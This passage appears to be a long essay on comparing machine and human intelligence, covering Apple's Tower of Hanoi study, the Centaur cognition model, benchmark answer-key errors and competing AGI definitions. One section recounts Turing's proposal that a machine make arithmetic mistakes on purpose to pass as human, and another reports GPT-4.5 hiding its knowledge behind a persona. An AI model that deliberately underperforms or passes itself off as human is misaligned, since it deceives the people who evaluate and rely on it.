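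The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small towers but failed almost completely by about ten disks. They did no better when the researchers gave them the rule for solving the puzzle. Near the size at which they failed, they also began to produce less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their limit on output length. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but it had to be a complete list of legal moves that ended in the right position, so one wrong move out of 1,023 meant failure.

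Under this kind of scoring, a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse. If a solver gets each move right independently with probability *a*, its chance of a flawless solution is *a* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Flawless solutions if 99% of moves are right | Flawless solutions if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
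| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

The solver in the last column understands the puzzle equally well at every size, so a collapse in the score isn't in itself evidence of a collapse in reasoning. But a constant error rate doesn't explain Apple's finding that the models reasoned less on larger puzzles.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with help from Claude. Lawsen later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its criticisms were important. First, the models could produce only about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which they write. If a move takes ten tokens, this is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, so the models were certain to fail on the largest towers. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that would print the solution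 for 15 disks, they wrote one. Second, Apple had counted it against the models when they failed to solve a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, even in versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

The limit on output can't explain the failures at ten disks, where listing the moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reports mixed results. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when the researchers let them solve the tower in stages. But when the researchers tested only solvable river crossings, models succeeded on versions with more than 100 pairs.

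Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they describe how they gave a small language model the rule and the current position, asked it for one move, and repeated the question until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes. Suppose that each answer is right 99% of the time, that mistakes are independent and that there is only one tempting wrong move. The chance that the wrong move gets ahead by *v* votes first is

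1 / (1 + 99ᵛ)

With a lead of four votes, the chance of an error at any one step is about one in 96 million, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of any error in the whole solution. The result shows that even an unreliable model can carry out a very long procedure exactly if the software around it checks each step. It is weaker evidence about planning, since the researchers supplied the rule and divided up the work. The models Apple originally tested date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show what current models can do.

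Apple didn't test any people on the Tower of Hanoi. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who considered the paper a serious blow to language models, acknowledged that many people make mistakes with eight disks, which take 255 moves. He didn't think this excused the models, because people build computers to do such things reliably, and an AGI should be at least as dependable. That is a reasonable standard for a machine, but it is higher than human-level. To find out whether the models fell short of human level, researchers would have needed to ask people to write out all 1,023 moves for ten disks and fail anyone who made a single mistake.

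## Must a human-level machine make human mistakes?

Most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The models that Apple tested did too, but their mistakes weren't necessarily like human ones. A total score can't show whether a machine behaves like people, because it can score as well as they do while behaving differently.

Suppose that a person and a machine each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the questions. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure that discounts this chance agreement:

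error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a machine each miss 20 of 100 questions, their error consistency is 1 if they miss the same 20. It is 0 if they are both right or both wrong on only 68 questions, the number expected by chance. In image-recognition tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that people tended to make similar mistakes to one another, while the mistakes of the neural networks of the time matched people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

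Making different mistakes from humans can be an advantage when a machine checks a person's work. If two accountants miss the same 5% of errors in a set of accounts, the second check catches nothing new. But if a machine does the second check and also misses 5%, with misses unrelated to the accountant's, only about 0.25% of the errors get past both.

### Turing's deliberate mistakes

In Alan Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the objection that a few arithmetic problems would expose the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player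 waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error or reveal whether the player is a machine.

A machine that can add correctly and then choose a believable wrong answer has more ability than one that can only add, yet its answer is worse. Turing recognized that the imitation game might be unfair to machines for a similar reason. A person pretending to be a machine would fail at once because their arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, and a machine might think very differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one", but thought it wouldn't matter if a machine could play the game well anyway. On this account, passing is evidence of intelligence, but failing isn't evidence that a machine lacks it.

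### The Turing test in 2025

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a test with 126 psychology students and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each questioner had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was the person. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 of these games.

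| System | Told to adopt a persona? | Share of games in which the questioner chose it as the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The researchers told the model to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. These instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, although they gave it no new knowledge and required it to hide much of what it had, so the test was not a test of ability.

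The questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they weren't looking mainly for ability either. When they considered knowledge, a lack of it was one of the better clues that they were talking to a person.

Perfect imitation would give a success rate of 50%. GPT-4.5's rate was 73%, so its messages were distinguishable from real people's, but questioners took the difference as a sign of humanity. If they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right 73% of the time.

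Turing's own forecast was less demanding. He expected that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that figure even without the persona, as questioners were right in 64% of games.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. Their result is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could pass for a human in a short chat, which is useful for fraud, but it doesn't show that the model could do a human's job. Longer conversations, expert questioners or a reward for correct verdicts might have changed the result.

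### A model trained on people's choices

A stricter test of resemblance is whether a machine can predict what individual people will do, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to do this. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. During training, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's choice, even when that choice was a mistake.

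The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured its predictions with

negative log-likelihood = average of −log(probability the model gave to the person's actual choice)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. It beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. No model could reach zero, because people's choices are noisy.

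Binz and colleagues then tested the model on experiments that weren't in its training data. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the original, a player picks a spaceship that usually flies to one of two planets but sometimes to the other, then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Another experiment had three slot machines, while the slot-machine experiments in the training data had either two or more than three. A third used logic questions.

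| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the magic-carpet game, Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 60%, compared with 54% for the psychological model. The gap was larger for the slot machines, but there the psychological model was a weak comparison. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a game with two machines, and with three it scored 0.98, only a little better than the 1.10 for random guessing.

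Like people, Centaur was also worse at predicting the moves of an artificial player than those of human players. In a set of simple games, it correctly predicted 64% of the human players' moves but only 35% of the artificial player's. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure comes from this one study.

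### Predicting a person and acting like one

A model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them when it makes its own. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds with two slot machines. The left machine is better for the first 50 rounds, and the right one is better after that. The player notices after a few losses and switches to the right machine in round 56. A rule that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule plays by itself and starts on the left, it stays there for all 100 rounds.

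Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found signs of this problem in Centaur. When it played a game like this one by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. In another slot-machine game, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur didn't. It also made many more mistakes than people in a card-sorting game where the rule changes without warning.

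Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the second of these games. The two groups examined different features of its play, so both reports can be accurate. Together they suggest that, when it plays independently, Centaur reproduces some human patterns but not others.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments. They replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always choose the option labelled J. Centaur mostly did not follow it and still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat choices.

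Ignoring the instruction to choose J every time may have been sensible, because Centaur was trained to predict what people do and the transcripts showed people sometimes making other choices. Its predictions were also significantly better with the original instructions, so it must have made some use of them. The stronger evidence against understanding is that on two of the four tasks, Centaur beat the specialized models even when it was given only the list of earlier choices.

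Centaur's memory is also far from human. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to a report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). Such recall would be an outstanding result on a memory test, but it is a serious error in a model of human memory.

### Does the same behaviour mean the same mechanism?

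Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that even a perfect match with human behaviour wouldn't show that Centaur works as people do, because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. They call the mistaken inference an "ascription fallacy". Their framework, LAPITHS, rates a system from 0 to 1 on how far its design follows psychological theories of the task, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how closely its results match people's. The first rating counts for half the total. On the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.17, 0.37 and 0.96, for a total of 0.42.

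The first rating is low because Centaur differs from the theories in three ways. According to the theories, people adjust their estimates after each reward, but Centaur's parameters stay fixed during the game. People can hold only three or four items in mind, but Centaur can consult the whole transcript. People can also plan by combining the chance of reaching each planet with the value of what they expect to find there, and Da Pelo and colleagues see no explicit mechanism for this in Centaur. They based that judgement on Centaur's design and didn't search the network for signs of planning. The rating also assumes the theories are right about people.

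Part of the third rating comes from the formula

accuracy match = 1 / (1 + |machine's result − human result|)

If people get 80% of questions right, a machine that gets 100% has a match score of 0.83, the same as one that gets 60%. The match score makes sense as a measure of resemblance but not of ability, and for Centaur it doesn't work well even as a measure of resemblance. In place of a human result, Da Pelo and colleagues used a psychological model's score of 0.58 for predicting people's choices. Centaur scored 0.51 and lost marks for the difference, although a lower score means better predictions.

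Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether ordinary language models could match Centaur without its special training. The best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 on 300 human decisions, close to Centaur's published 0.51. But the researchers had given the models a file listing which aliens would hand over treasure in each round, which the human players couldn't know. Without the current round's results, Maverick's score worsened to 0.67, almost as bad as guessing. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

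Brain scans raise a similar problem. Binz and colleagues reported that training on people's choices made Centaur's internal states better at predicting brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues asked ordinary models to write down the expected activity in 14 brain regions, and the answers correlated with real scans at up to 0.93. The models had seen an example of a typical pattern, so they may have done little more than copy it. The result shows that a high correlation with brain activity can be easy to get, though the two methods are too different to compare directly.

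*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. The paper points out that such a model could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not people produced them. Marcel Binz partly agrees. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories.

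Binz and colleagues, for example, wanted to explain how people choose between two products using four expert ratings. Another AI model produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in those cases people had followed a more reliable expert over the majority. When the researchers blended the two parts of the rule, it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and was simple enough to understand.

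In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers tested those theories on ten experiments with real people. They report that such theories can apply to people too. If so, Centaur can be useful to psychologists even if it doesn't work the way the human mind does.

The critics are right that good predictions don't establish a shared mechanism. This is a serious problem for a theory of human thinking, but a much smaller one for a claim that a machine is human-level, because such claims are usually about what the machine can do.

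### Judging people and machines by the same rules

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows how to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should allow for the same gap in machines and put people and machines under similar constraints before comparing them.

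Some image-recognition programs label pictures that look like random static as animals. People seem unlikely to make that mistake, but they can answer "static", while the program has to pick from its list of labels. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such pictures and asked them to guess the machine's label from a set of options. People chose it more often than chance. They may not have seen the pictures as the machine did, but comparing people who could answer freely with a program that could not had exaggerated the difference.

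Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind found a similar problem in earlier tests of whether people and language models could match verbs to nouns in sentences such as "The dogs that the farmer near the trees feeds bark." The models did worse than chance on some of the hardest sentences, which seemed to show that they couldn't handle this kind of structure. But the people had gone through a training session first, while the models had started with no instructions or examples. When Lampinen gave a larger model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had, and it also handled more complicated sentences than they had been given. The human data suggested that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

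Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two errors that can distort comparisons between machines and people. The first is to assume that a machine lacks an ability whenever it fails, even if the cause was incidental, such as an unclear question. Researchers excuse a person who misreads a question or gets tired, so treating every machine error as a lack of ability is a double standard. The second error is to dismiss a machine's success because it used a method that people don't. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network could add, even though it did so in a way few people would, by treating the numbers as angles and combining them using trigonometry.

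Blaming a machine's failure on something other than a lack of ability requires evidence, just as it does for a person. Testers can get that evidence by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. OpenAI did this when it changed the ARC-AGI-3 settings, and its model's higher score showed that the earlier result had understated the model's ability.

A machine's method still matters for predicting where it will fail. KataGo's weakness against encircling attacks did not show in its results against professionals. But establishing such a weakness requires finding positions that the program plays badly, and an unfamiliar method is only a reason to look for them.

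### When the answer key is wrong

Human mistakes can also enter a test through its answer key. Suppose the people who wrote the key for a multiple-choice test got 5% of the answers wrong. A machine that answers every question correctly would score 95%.

| Test-taker (invented figures) | Really correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect machine | 100% | 95% |
| Expert whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's | 98% | 93.1% |
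| Person who makes 40 of the key's 50 mistakes and no others | 96% | 99% |
| Author of the key | 95% | 100% |

A machine that answers every question correctly scores lower than the person who wrote the answer key, because the key counts that person's mistakes as correct. Someone who reads the scores as accuracy would conclude that the machine still needs to improve.

If a test-taker's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, the expected score is

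score = *a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e* / (*k* − 1)

where *a* is the test-taker's true accuracy, *e* is the share of wrong answers in the key, and *k* is the number of options. The second term covers the rare cases where the test-taker happens to pick the same wrong option as the key. With *e* at 5% and *k* at 4, the score rises steadily with true accuracy, so a wrong key lowers everyone's score but keeps them in the right order. The order can change when some test-takers share the key's mistakes. This could happen to a model that learned from labels by the same people, or that saw the key during training. On this test, any score above 95% is a warning sign, because it requires matching some of the wrong answers.

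Such errors are common in real benchmarks. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, including at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's. Aryo Gema and colleagues later estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test for language models, contained an error.

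Models have already outperformed a benchmark's answer key. In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected more careful labels for ImageNet's test pictures and found that the best models matched the new labels more closely than the original labels did. Recent models had also improved less on the new labels than on the original ones, so some of the apparent progress had come from learning quirks of the original labels.

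Disagreement limits how well anyone can match the answer key, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that 70% of people find a comment rude and 30% don't, and that the key records the opinion of one person chosen at random. The best answer is "rude", which matches the key 70% of the time. A second person chosen at random matches it only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A machine that always gives the majority's opinion would beat this human baseline by 12 points without any knowledge of rudeness that most people lack.

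Researchers can raise the limit by asking several experts to review the key. But if the experts recheck only the questions that one model got "wrong", they will correct the errors that lowered its score and miss those it shares with the key, so its score can only rise. Rechecking a random sample as well gives an estimate of how many errors remain, and so of the highest score an honest test-taker could expect.

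## Can a machine with very uneven abilities be human-level?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Proving it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

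A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof passed several independent checking programs. Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one of these programs checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

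Other results came before it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Computational Complexity, 2026). A month later, the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

AI systems still do badly at some things that most adults manage. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Anthropic's estimate of what robots can do on the job is much higher, but it mostly concerns limited settings. GPT-6 Astra's score on HiL-Bench, the most recent of these findings, is only 65%. HiL-Bench tests whether a model asks for missing information, as office workers do every day. Models also don't keep learning as people do. A 2024 study that Margondai and colleagues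 cite found that a model trained on one thing after another tends to lose what it learned earlier.

Researchers call this pattern "jagged intelligence". *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains the term as an uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do.

### What a proof implies about other abilities

Human abilities tend to go together, so we could safely assume that a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could also follow a recipe. As with bar exams, the same inference is much less safe for a machine. Williams speculates that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding, and a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not rule this out.

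People also judge how hard a task is from their experience with other people. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. If experts can be so wrong about when a machine will do something hard, there is little reason to trust their intuition that it must already be able to do something easy.

Mathematical ability is itself uneven. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, Gowers (2026) rejected the idea that language models are good only at finding counterexamples, but doubted that they were better than all people at every aspect of mathematics. Gowers reasoned that if they were, their speed would have produced a flood of results. OpenAI's 706 results came two months later. They weaken this argument but don't prove that models are better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, because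 a machine could produce that many results by being very good at some kinds of problem and poor at others.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and argues that a real AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. He is right that the proof isn't evidence of what Claude can do alone. But needing a guide doesn't put Claude below human level, since hardly any mathematician could have proved the Riemann hypothesis even with a guide.

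### Does general intelligence allow for gaps?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, argue that it does, and that large language models already have it. The four researchers come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four things that they think general intelligence doesn't require:

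- Perfection, because even experts have gaps in their knowledge of their own subjects.
- Universality, because nobody can do every cognitive task.
- Similarity to people, because the human brain is only one way to build a mind.
- Superintelligence, because people are generally intelligent without it.

Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers reading, writing and holding an adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. In February, they judged that leading models had reached the expert tier. The Riemann proof is a step towards the top tier, though Alpöge shares the credit and mathematicians don't yet know how revolutionary its ideas are.

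The comparison with people is a persuasive argument against requiring perfection, since a physicist who can't read music or speak Japanese is still generally intelligent. But the physicist could learn both, whereas some of a machine's gaps are in the ability to learn and remember. Everyone lacks some skills, but that doesn't show that a system can lack one of the capacities people use to acquire them and still be human-level.

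Chen and colleagues do address learning. In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compare a chess master who took ten years to learn with one who took one year, and say that both play equally well. This is a good reply to the complaint that models need too much training data, but it doesn't help with a model that can't retain what happens after its training ends.

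Philosophers raised other objections on the same page. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do, yet treats counting tasks that involve a body as anthropocentric bias. Tim Maudlin argued that a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible message could imitate a person perfectly without being intelligent, so good answers alone can't show that a machine is intelligent. His objection is strong if AGI means having a mind like a person's. It matters less if AGI means being able to do what people do, since a table with an adequate reply to everything would have no gaps.

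### The same model, two verdicts

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reached a similar conclusion to Chen and colleagues but gave less argument for it. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Wired, quoted in Gizmodo). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

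OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. These are impressive results on difficult tests, but they are evidence of the model's strongest abilities, and a claim of general intelligence also needs evidence about its weakest ones.

ARC Prize, which doesn't regard the model as an AGI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. "Any" is much stricter than the "almost all" in the *Nature* essay, because being unable to learn one ordinary skill disqualifies a system under ARC Prize's definition but may not under the essay's. The two sides could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is an AGI.

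### When one weak ability limits the rest

The best argument against calling a very uneven machine human-level is that many tasks need several abilities at once. Running a small project, for example, takes reading, planning, arithmetic, tact and a memory of what everyone agreed last month. A machine that plans superbly but forgets the agreement may plan the wrong project.

A simple model with invented figures shows how much one weak ability can matter. Assume that a task needs ten abilities, that each works independently, that the task fails if any of them fails, and that half-finished work and second attempts don't count. The chance of success is then the product of the separate chances. A person whose ten abilities each work 95% of the time would succeed about 60% of the time. A machine with nine abilities that each work 99.9% of the time and a memory that works 20% of the time would succeed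 about 20% of the time.

| Share of tasks that need memory | Person's success rate | Machine's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 99% |
| A quarter | 62% | 79% |
| Half | 61% | 59% |
| All | 60% | 20% |

Every task in the table uses the other nine abilities. The machine does better than the person as long as fewer than about 47% of tasks need memory. Its strengths can more than make up for the missing ability across a mixture of tasks, even though they can't on any single task that needs it. So the argument from interdependence is only as strong as the evidence that almost all tasks need the weak ability.

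The best-known human case of such a gap is Henry Molaison. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form hardly any new lasting memories of facts or events. William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, which is above average. He could hold a conversation but would soon forget having had it, and he needed care for the rest of his life. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, but few would have hired him to manage a project. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with memory disorders and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence.

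A severe gap in memory is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a machine can do what a typical adult does, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it is intelligent. Most people who argue about AGI and jobs or the economy mean the first claim.

Developers may also be able to work around the gap. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, although the model's underlying knowledge was the same. This is good evidence that better record-keeping can replace memory within a game, but weak evidence about a job that lasts for months, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect such substitutes to fail. An employer could test that prediction by giving a model and a new recruit the same job for three months and checking what each had learned from its mistakes.

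### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the premise of the debate. He said in December 2025 that general intelligence doesn't exist, because people are highly specialized for the problems they meet in the physical and social world. In his view, they seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve.

LeCun supported this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting those patterns into "yes" and "no". A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be set up in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways, so it can follow only a vanishingly small share of those rules.

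Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat. He used "general" to mean that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess and airliners, which evolution can't have prepared them for.

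The calculation does refute universality, but it would refute it for any machine that anyone could build. Nearly all of the rules it counts are also patternless, like the random sequences in the no-free-lunch theorem, and useless. Hassabis's distinction is therefore a sound defence of the word "general". However, his standard is too easy to meet to serve as a test, because a very simple computer with unlimited time and memory would also meet it.

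In a 2026 paper, LeCun and three co-authors proposed a different target, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with it could learn to outdo people at any important task they do, and could also take on useful tasks that people can't do. On this view, uneven abilities are acceptable as long as the system can quickly learn a missing skill when someone needs it. Like Chollet, they emphasize learning, but their definition still requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

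In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They argued that the term creates an illusion of agreement, makes value judgements look like technical ones, and encourages claims too vague to test. They recommended more specific and varied goals, and a larger say for the people affected. This is sensible advice for planning research, but it doesn't help someone who has to respond when a company announces that AGI has arrived.

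### Generality over which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* keeps the term but requires anyone who uses it to fill in four blanks. The paper writes the claim that an agent *A* is an AGI as

AGI(*A* | 𝒯, μ, Π, *B*)

Here 𝒯 is the set of tasks that count, μ is how often each one comes up, Π is the scoring rule, and *B* is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. According to the paper, a claim of AGI that doesn't specify these is undefined rather than false.

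The notation is useful for uneven machines because it allows more than one way to summarize the same results. One is the average score over tasks drawn from μ. A stricter one is the highest score the agent reaches on all but a share δ of the tasks. For example, a machine might score 99 on 92% of tasks and 10 on the remaining 8%, while a person scores 80 on everything.

| Summary | Machine | Person |
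|---|---|---|
| Average score | 92 | 80 |
| Score reached on all but 10% of tasks | 99 | 80 |
| Score reached on all but 5% of tasks | 10 | 80 |

The machine is far ahead if its users can tolerate failure on one task in ten, but far behind if they can tolerate it on only one in twenty. The average may suit someone who uses the machine to draft ideas, but anyone who wants it to run a pharmacy unsupervised should use the last row.

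The paper also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can remove a system's AGI status. In the example, if the permitted share of failures is exactly 8%, the machine's strict score is 99. If its bad tasks rise to 8.1% of the total, the score drops to 10. Most of this drop comes from having a cutoff. The machine's average falls by less than a tenth of a point, and a person just above a cutoff would be in the same position.

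Another of its theorems is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. A system therefore can't rely on such a program to certify itself. Researchers can still test a particular system on a sample of tasks and state how confident they are.

### Putting one claim through the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, offers a procedure called DAF-AGI for governments and others who have to judge AGI claims by definitions they didn't write. The procedure scores each definition on five criteria to assess how well it could settle a public dispute. The paper groups definitions by what they count as an achievement, so two definitions that both use the term "human-level" can belong to different groups. The next step is to establish who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets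 it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it.

The paper applies this to the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. That claim holds under only one group of definitions. The table also shows what the late-2026 evidence implies for the more specific claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

| What counts as an achievement | Paper's verdict on the general claim | GPT-6 Astra |
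|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Passes | Passes if "many tasks" is enough |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided | Far from shown, with 21% of projects passed on the Remote Labor Index |
| A profile of mental abilities | Fails | Unknown without a full set of scores |
| Efficient learning of new skills | Fails | Much stronger than before, after ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize says no |
| A place on a scale of capabilities | Fails | Undecided until someone fixes the list of tasks |
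| None, because AGI isn't a usable category | Refuses to answer | Refuses to answer |

The paper bases its verdicts on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the row on learning shows how quickly such verdicts can become outdated. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is better than for the earlier systems, but the model still doesn't meet most of the definitions.

The claim came from the president of the company that sells the model, and he supplied no definition for anyone to certify. ARC Prize, an outside organization, checked one ability and drew a different conclusion. As the paper points out, a standard needs independent scrutiny when its author profits from it, though the profit doesn't make the standard false.

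DAF-AGI also needs some scrutiny, because a single researcher chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration. The paper acknowledges that others must apply the procedure before anyone can call it validated. DAF-AGI's main practical benefit may be that it forces anyone making a claim to specify which people, tasks and conditions they mean.

### Moving the goalposts

People who deny that AGI has arrived are often accused of moving the goalposts, that is, of changing the standard once a machine was about to meet it. Sometimes the change was justified. For example, Deep Blue's victory showed that a program could win at chess without being able to do anything else, so dropping chess as a test of general intelligence afterwards corrected a mistake about what chess measured.

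ARC Prize's refusal is also unlikely to be an excuse, because it gave its warning about perfect scores at launch, before the results were in. But ARC Prize designs each new test around what current machines can't do, so machines will usually fail some test in the series, however capable they become. A low score on the newest test is therefore evidence of a gap, but not much evidence of its size. Chollet proposed a stopping point in 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

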